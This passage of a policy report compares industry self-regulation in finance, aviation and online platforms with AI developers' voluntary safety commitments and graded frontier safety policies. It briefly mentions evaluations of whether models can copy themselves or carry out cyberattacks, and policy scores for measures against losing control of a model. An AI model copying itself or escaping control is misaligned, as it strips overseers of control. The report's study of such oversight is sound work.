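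The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) resembles INPO but also holds public authority. It is a private non-profit funded by more than 3,000 brokerage firms, and a firm must generally belong to it to trade securities with the American public. FINRA writes conduct rules, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. If it bars a broker, no member firm may employ that person, so in practice the broker must leave the trade.

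The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews both FINRA's rules and its disciplinary decisions, which protects the firms FINRA regulates as well as the public. FINRA must file its rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most substantive changes need the SEC's approval before they take effect. A firm or broker that FINRA has disciplined can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

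Compulsory membership prevents careless companies from staying outside. But it also means that researchers cannot measure FINRA's effect, like INPO's, by comparing members with non-members. Two layers of oversight can still both fail. Neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008, although Madoff ran a registered brokerage and the SEC had received detailed warnings. The fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which the SEC had jurisdiction over but FINRA did not.

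A voluntary scheme in the same industry did worse. In 2004 the SEC set up a programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its certification work. Boeing's engineers, for example, can examine parts of a new aircraft on the agency's behalf and determine whether they meet its rules. The FAA delegates this work because companies know more than the government and have more people, which is also the reason Braithwaite gave for having companies inspect themselves. In 2011 the National Commission praised the arrangement as a good example of sharing experts. Aviation's record supported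 that view, since major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to about 4 or 5 by 1991, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA staff responsible for certifying the plane did not fully understand the change.

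An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system in its certification documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the agency. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these engineers and other delegates. In September 2020, the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that some delegates had known about problems without telling the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who replied reported undue pressure.

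The inquiries disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue, with improvements. Congress also kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve individual delegates and forbids companies from interfering with their work. An agency probably could not certify a modern airliner without the manufacturer's engineers, so the practical dispute is over how many of its own experts the agency needs to check their work.

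### What the cases have in common

King, who co-wrote two of the Responsible Care studies described above, has suggested that effective programmes share three features. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, these are an outside threat (such as regulation or pressure from campaigners), an impartial check on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The four cases suggest a similar list: a shared fate, inspection, sanctions and a capable public authority.

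| Scheme | Shared fate | Inspection | Sanctions | Public authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Strong after Bhopal | None from outside until 2005, then private auditors | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | No part in running the scheme | No clear gain on pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
| INPO | Strong after Three Mile Island | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the regulator | NRC can close a plant | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
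| FINRA | Moderate | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC reviews rules and penalties | No comparison group |
| Boeing's delegated work | Strong | Boeing's employees acting for the FAA | FAA can refuse certification | FAA, relying heavily on Boeing | Long safety gains, then two crashes |

This is weak evidence about which condition matters. INPO had all four, so its success cannot show whether inspections would have worked without the insurance or the NRC. Scholars also tend to study schemes that already look successful, and the National Commission chose its examples to persuade the oil industry. Barnett and King warn against assuming that an institution exists to solve a problem and then inferring that it has solved it.

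Responsible Care offers better evidence because researchers could compare members with non-members. The certification studies come closest to testing a single condition, because the association added outside inspection while much else in the programme stayed the same. Their results suggest that inspection does little by itself. The accident results, if they are right, suggest that a scheme can sometimes help without any of the formal controls. Aviation had every item on the list in some form, so the Boeing case suggests that having them all is not enough to make a scheme work.

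Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record. Regulators do not choose at random whom to inspect or threaten, so these patterns may partly reflect differences between the plants. Still, they suggest that commitments made to avoid a penalty are less reliable than those made freely, and that regulators need to monitor even companies that commit sincerely.

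Evidence from offshore drilling supports the same conclusion. The National Commission found that from 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required a complete safety management system, while the American industry had blocked such a rule. Other differences between the two regions could explain part of the gap, but the technology and the companies probably don't explain much of it.

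### Do frontier developers meet the conditions?

Frontier developers depend on each other's safety to some extent, because a catastrophe at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. Only about a dozen have published safety policies, fewer than INPO's 22 members. One company's failure can hurt even its direct competitors. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

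But some developers have more at stake than others. King and Lenox found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care than diversified ones. By that logic, Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on their models, have more reason to protect the industry's reputation than Google or Microsoft, which have large businesses elsewhere. The chemical and nuclear schemes began after disasters. If AI developers also need a disaster to bring them together, their scheme will come too late for the dangers that safety policies are supposed to prevent, and Responsible Care suggests that they might respond with better public relations.

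INPO's kind of inspection would be harder to copy. Nuclear operators ran a small number of known designs at fixed sites, and regulation limited the competition between them, so they risked little by letting in an engineer from another company. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see trade secrets worth a great deal to OpenAI. The head of the offshore drilling regulator raised the same difficulty when an INPO for the oil industry was suggested. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor would avoid this problem, but they would need enough skill to find what developers miss. INPO paid industry salaries for this reason, and in 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million.

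Inspections would also have to be more frequent. INPO's two-year cycle suits reactors that run for decades, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in two years. Inspectors would need to judge results as well as paperwork. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, which is close to the kind of check that made no measurable difference in the chemical industry.

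Voluntary safety policies are weakest on sanctions. A developer that breaks its own policy does not lose its insurance, as a nuclear operator might, or its right to do business, as a broker might. Its competitors could agree to punish it, but they would have to worry about antitrust law, as the chemical companies did. Chief executives could also meet in private and embarrass a colleague whose company had received a bad grade. This worked at INPO partly because every executive wanted the weakest plant to improve, whereas some AI developers competing to release the best model would benefit from a rival's problems.

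A public authority can impose the sanctions that self-regulation lacks, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, but it also needs to understand what it regulates. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX in 2017, but it approved the aircraft because its staff did not know what MCAS could do, and the people who did know worked for Boeing. No US federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. The EU and some American states have given public authorities a role, but those authorities will depend on developers for much of what they know.

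## How does platform regulation combine company rules with public oversight?

For years, social media companies wrote their own rules about what people may post, enforced them and handled appeals, with little outside supervision. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) still lets companies write most of the rules, but users can challenge a company's decisions and a regulator can fine it. Australia's regulator can also replace an industry's draft rules with its own.

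### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram ban much legal content, such as most nudity, and the company can change them at any time. In 2020 it gave the final decision on some removals to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians. Meta funds the Board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish members for decisions it dislikes. Users who have lost an appeal inside Meta can ask the Board to hear their case, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board hears a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of requests.

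Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must follow the Board's decision to restore or remove a post, unless doing so would break the law. Meta has also promised to apply the decision to identical posts in the same context where feasible. Anything broader is a recommendation, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject. The Board cannot rewrite Meta's rules, change how its software ranks posts, or fine the company.

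In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because the pictures showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health awareness. The company restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board still ruled against it. The Board also recommended that the company tell users when software has removed their posts, but could not require it to do so.

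The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, when the Board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how the news feed had affected the reach of Trump's posts. The Board upheld the suspension but gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that the company's rules provided for, and Facebook settled on two years. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the Board complained that the company had acted hastily, but it could not stop the changes.

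### What happens to a removed post under the DSA

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Under it, platforms still decide whether to allow nudity, but they must publish their rules in plain language, including how they use software and human reviewers to enforce them. They must also tell users about significant changes and apply the rules objectively, with regard for rights such as freedom of expression.

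Suppose Instagram removes a similar breast cancer post by a user in Spain. By the time the removal takes effect, Meta must tell her what it did, which facts it relied on, which rule she broke and how she can appeal. It must also tell her whether software found the post or made the decision, a disclosure that the Oversight Board could only recommend. Meta then sends this explanation, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs.

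Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a user whose post Meta removes has at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. Meta may not leave the decision on her complaint to software alone, and it must promptly restore the post if the complaint shows that she broke no rule. During the DSA's first three years, this right was of little use on Facebook and Instagram because users could appeal but could not give reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's explanation and let her attach up to three files.

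If Meta rejects her complaint, she can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the case is very complex, and can charge her no more than a nominal fee. If she wins, Meta pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes Meta nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The decision does not bind Meta. She can sue at any stage to get a court judgment that would, though few people would do so over one post.

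The outside bodies are open to far more users than the Oversight Board, which hears very few of the appeals it receives, but unlike the Board they cannot bind the platform. By the Commission's count, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so this does not mean that half of all removals are wrong. The disputes are also very few compared with the many millions of posts that platforms remove.

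### One risk through the yearly cycle

Individual appeals cannot deal with dangers that come from the design of a whole service. The DSA therefore has further rules for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, so OpenAI will have to follow these rules for that service.

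Take fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The DSA sets out a yearly cycle for dealing with a risk of this kind:

1. Meta assesses the systemic risks of its services at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to affect them critically. These include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. It must consider how its advertising system and fake accounts contribute.
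2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. It could, for example, change how it selects advertisements, but the choice is largely its own.
3. It pays an independent firm to audit its compliance at least once a year. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is simply positive, Meta has one month to adopt the firm's recommendations or explain in writing why it will not.
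4. Within three months of receiving the audit report, Meta publishes it together with the risk assessment, the measures and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but the regulators receive everything.

Researchers can check what the company reports. A university researcher who is independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger trade secrets or security. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

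This is management-based regulation, and it covers both the study and the action in Coglianese and Lazer's table. The DSA also requires a compliance department whose head reports directly to the company's top management body, and only that body can remove the head. The head can warn the body about a risk. Unlike Braithwaite's scheme, the DSA does not make it a crime for the head of compliance to fail to tell the regulator when managers overrule the department.

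Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports the European Commission's view that Meta named scam advertisements as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the risk stayed largely the same throughout. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had not studied or limited this risk well enough. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* estimates that millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta did not look closely enough at advertisements that use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments, and that it had not adapted its measures to catch fake accounts that post scams in bulk.

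Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both sides' figures could be right, because the number of advertisements removed does not measure how many stayed up or how much money people lost. If the Commission confirms its findings, Meta will have gone through the cycle four times without dealing properly with a risk it had itself identified.

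### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that only the Commission enforces the risk duties. National regulators share the rest of the work. The Commission's powers resemble the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It can demand documents, inspect offices and require a company to explain its algorithms. It can then open formal proceedings and send preliminary findings, to which the company may reply.

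A company can often end a case by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. Otherwise the Commission can find a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that has broken its risk duties must also submit an action plan and pay for an audit of how it carries out the plan. As a last resort, a national court can block access to a service for four weeks at a time, but only if the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

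The European Commission publishes a record of its cases. The table shows how long it took to reach five of the outcomes.

| Company | Subject | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Temu | Inadequate risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
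| X | Misleading checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | Sale of illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta | Tools for reporting posts and appealing | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |

The TikTok case was fast because the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok withdrew them two days later. Like an injunction, a suspension order cuts off the profit from a breach. But the Commission can issue one only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence already points to a breach.

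AliExpress's fine was the largest under the DSA when *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reported it, but Meta could face a maximum fine of more than €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie. By early December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. The low number of fines does not by itself prove the critics right, since some cases ended in commitments and others are still open.

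Temu's case suggests that one penalty may not be enough. The Commission fined the online marketplace in May 2026 for assessing its risks badly, and accepted its action plan in October. In November, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) described new preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate. For example, Temu punished individual shops instead of the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could keep selling through others. Temu can still contest these findings.

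### How a voluntary code gained legal weight

False claims are often legal, so the EU could not deal with disinformation only by requiring platforms to remove illegal content. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, whose commitments included making political advertising more transparent and acting against fake accounts. Each company chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own progress. The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and supplied too little data to measure its effects. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and more detailed reporting. It was still voluntary, and Twitter, now called X, left in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk.

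The DSA attaches legal consequences to codes like this without making them compulsory. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, describes how. Auditors must check every year whether very large platforms have kept the commitments they signed. The Commission may count following the code as one of the measures the DSA requires against systemic risks. If the Commission invites a platform to take part and the platform refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission can take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

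Signing a code does not prove that a platform complies with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and leaving one is not an offence. If signatories repeatedly break a code, the European Commission can only invite them to act. To fine a company, it has to show a breach of the DSA itself, such as a failure to limit a systemic risk.

Before the disinformation code gained its new status on 1 July 2025, Google, YouTube and Microsoft withdrew from some of its commitments, including those on fact-checking. The main argument for withdrawing was that the audits would create legal risks. Interface finds this unconvincing, because a platform that rejects an agreed measure has to show that some other measure works. It also suspects that some companies wanted to please the US government. Because the withdrawals were partial, auditors could give a company a good report for keeping its easy promises after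 it has dropped the difficult ones.

When Twitter left the code, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned that the company's compliance with EU law would be scrutinized vigorously and urgently. The Commission opened proceedings that December, partly over how the platform handled manipulated information. It fined the platform two years later, but for other breaches. By November 2026 the Commission had not fined any platform over disinformation, so companies had little evidence that leaving the code would lead to a penalty.

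### Australia's registered codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight branches of the online industry, including social media, search engines and app stores. They submit the drafts to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, who can register a code if it gives the community appropriate protection. A registered code applies to every company in that branch, including those that had no part in writing it, and companies cannot opt out. If a draft is too weak, the Commissioner can impose a binding standard instead.

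In June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five codes on the most harmful illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. She rejected two others, for messaging services and for a broad group of websites, apps and file storage services, because she thought they did too little to make companies detect known abuse images. She wrote standards for both groups, and the standards took effect in December 2024.

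She also held back the code for search engines, because companies had begun to add generative AI to their search products and the draft did not cover it. The industry rewrote the draft, and she registered the new version that September. Companies had a reason to improve their text because they would otherwise have had to follow hers. Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid relies on the same kind of threat.

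If a company breaks a registered code, the Commissioner can order it to comply, and ignoring the order can bring a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. If a company breaks a standard, she can seek a penalty without first issuing an order. In November 2025, a company that ran popular services for making fake nude pictures blocked Australian users after the Commissioner formally warned it. This is evidence that the rules can change a company's behaviour, but not that abuse material has become rarer overall. The scheme also requires a regulator expert enough to recognise a weak draft and write a better one.

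### Is compliance more than formal?

The DSA's transparency duties have produced a huge amount of data, but much of it is poor. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) reviewed the early research in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* and found that platforms' reports to the Commission's database often said only that a post had broken their terms of service, without naming the term. Platforms rarely linked to the rule or explained why a post was illegal. The user in Spain might therefore receive a statement of reasons that does not help her write an appeal.

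Some of the data was contradictory. Facebook and Instagram described extensive moderation by software alone in their transparency reports, yet they listed no fully automated decisions in the database. X also listed none, although its reports mentioned some automation. The platforms may have used different definitions in the two places, or one set of figures may be wrong. The Commission caused part of the problem, because its database had no separate field for action against a whole account and platforms had to enter such cases as "other".

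Tessa and colleagues propose two checks. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 10,000 comments for hate speech in March. The first check is to count the matching entries in the database. If the numbers match, the platform is consistent, but it supplied both figures and could have made the same mistake twice. The second check is to obtain the platform's own records of the comments and work out independently what it removed and why. This requires access to internal data. The DSA provides for that access, but early applicants struggled to get data because request forms were hard to find, the conditions were narrow, and replies were slow and vague.

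These studies cover the DSA's first years, and the Commission has since tried to fix some of the faults. It introduced standard templates for transparency reports in 2025, and detailed rules on researchers' access took effect that October. The templates should make platforms easier to compare, but they will not show whether a company's figures are accurate.

Interface found no good evidence that the voluntary codes change what platforms do, and warned that they could remain a box-ticking exercise. Under an older code on hate speech, removals improved at first, then levelled off and eventually declined. Platforms have a lot of freedom to choose the benchmarks for their own audits, so outsiders have no consistent way to judge the results. Large companies have the resources to take part in lengthy drafting, while campaigners and small firms often do not. The Commission also helps create the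 codes and later judges how well they work. Interface adds that it may be too early to judge the codes, because they had only just become part of the DSA when it wrote.

Meta's tool for reporting illegal posts is a clearer example of formal compliance. The DSA requires such a tool to be easy to use, but users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to get through Meta's. They also had to give a legal justification, and a message suggested that they consult a lawyer first. An inspector with a checklist might have recorded only that the tool existed. The Commission tested how it worked in practice and objected. Meta has now promised, 31 months after the Commission opened its case, to make the tool accessible within two clicks.

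## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Whether developers have kept their voluntary safety commitments depends on what they published, how adequate it is, and what they did afterwards. A developer can publish a safety policy and then ignore it, or faithfully follow one that is too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can easily check whether a policy exists and can judge its content by reading it, but they know far less about developers' conduct because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

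### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, which developers call red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
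- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it

The three-page text did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept a promise, and it did not assign anyone to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* For example, they split the promise about model weights into cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits on who has access. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it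 had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. The average was 53%.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | OpenAI, 83% | Inflection, 37% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | IBM, 53% | Several at 37% |
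| July 2024 | 1 | 13% | Apple, 13% | Apple, 13% |

Signing early probably did not cause the higher scores. Apart from Inflection, the first group was made up of the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited these companies' business better from the start.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. That pattern fits Braithwaite's expectation that companies keep the promises that are easy to keep. But the low security scores could also reflect secrecy, since describing security in detail helps thieves. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. It doesn't show that the company broke its word, because the signatories had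 promised to report on their models' abilities and limits, not on their security.

Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no sound or image models received full marks. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

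The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. For example, OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but didn't promise the White House it would do such testing until that July. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they did to meet each commitment, which would make it easier to tell new measures from old ones.

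### Who published a policy after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because one of the promises was to publish a policy. Twelve of the twenty signatories eventually did so, though xAI had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline and released its final version that August. IBM and Samsung kept the promise only in part, and the six companies that METR lists without a policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, broke it.

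Most of the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign the Seoul commitments. But Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the signatories pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix security flaws promptly. An updated text in July 2025 added a pledge to examine more closely how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

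Unlike if-then commitments, these pledges do not link particular safeguards to particular capability thresholds. The closest Chinese equivalent to such commitments is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025 as a model for developers. It has "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections, and "red lines", where it may have to stop development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require policies of this kind. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how it responded to them.

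### How strict are the policies?

Twelve companies published safety policies, but a policy can satisfy the duty to publish while promising very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risk, and organises its decisions. These four areas count equally towards the grade, and firm promises scored higher than clauses containing "may".

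Anthropic received the highest grade, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

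The columns measure different things, so the lower figures on the right do not mean that the companies became less careful. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable evidence of action, while Stelling and colleagues compared the policies with what people might expect of a nuclear operator. But the companies rank in a similar order, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead in both columns.

The grades are low largely because the policies are vague on the most important points. None gives the probability of severe harm that the company would accept or sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts that may get past a filter. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for dangers outside their chosen categories, and the median grade for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

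Stelling and colleagues concede that low grades may be natural in a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for how companies organise decisions, where it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. It would score only 39% for judging how much risk is acceptable. Better methods of measuring risk may require more research, but a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor now.

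Other graders would rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta because it also counted safety research and other conduct. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, the organisation behind the paper, helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

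In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's April 2025 framework using a method from design theory that classifies how strongly an object shapes what people do with it. A road sign that asks drivers to slow down makes a request, for example, while a locked gate leaves them no choice. The researchers concluded that the framework requests safety measures but never demands them.

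Their best evidence is how OpenAI makes decisions. Under the company's framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards when a model reaches the High or Critical level. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them, but the framework does not specify when it must.

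Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee, two of the highest marks in their study. They gave credit for having these bodies, which most developers lack, while Coggins and colleagues asked whether either could stop a determined chief executive. Both papers describe the provisions accurately. The board could stop a chief executive if its members were willing to.

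Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues count only three of 24 categories of AI risk as priorities for testing under the framework. But OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tests for problems such as bias elsewhere. They also argue that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" abilities, because OpenAI removed that level from the text. OpenAI says the level had played no part in its decisions, so removing it may have changed little. Finally, they suggest that a policy can guarantee nothing because it is only a document, but no voluntary policy could pass that test.

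### From the text to what companies do

A grader who sees only a company's published policy cannot tell whether the company does more or less than it says. The grade will be too low if the company takes precautions that it does not publish, and too high if it promises a great deal and does little. Even a detailed promise to test a model does not show that the tests are any good.

Companies occasionally break a promise in public. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft policy had also set numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds. xAI can say that it broke no rule because they had appeared only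 in a draft.

These cases became known because outsiders could see that the document was missing and the numbers had been deleted. Outsiders would need access to a company to find a skipped security measure or a hurried test, and all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as stating that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge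 and introduced the conditions that depend on competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons. According to PC Gamer, it saw little point in stopping alone while its rivals continued. Anthropic adds in the new policy that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong case that their models are safe, instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements for each level. It admits that companies may disagree about what makes a good case.

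Anthropic's own review of its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy found mixed results, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had led to somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write policies, and helped inspire state laws. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly.

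Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objects that Anthropic has largely replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He reads the new version of its safety policy as allowing it to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already done so. He adds that Anthropic sometimes changed the old requirements when they became inconvenient.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter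 wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Both accounts can be true. Anthropic broke no written promise, because it changed the policy openly and in a way the policy allowed. But people who relied on what employees told them, for example when deciding whether to work there, had reason to feel misled.

Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy public explanation of its changes with the 2025 revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, which came without a clear justification. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had promised to act if a model made AI research substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Its new version removed the number and the dates, referring only to "historical rates", and no longer named the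 internal councils responsible for decisions.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Four of the leading developers wrote policies in which a competitor's conduct affects their own duties, according to Stelling and colleagues:

- OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities.
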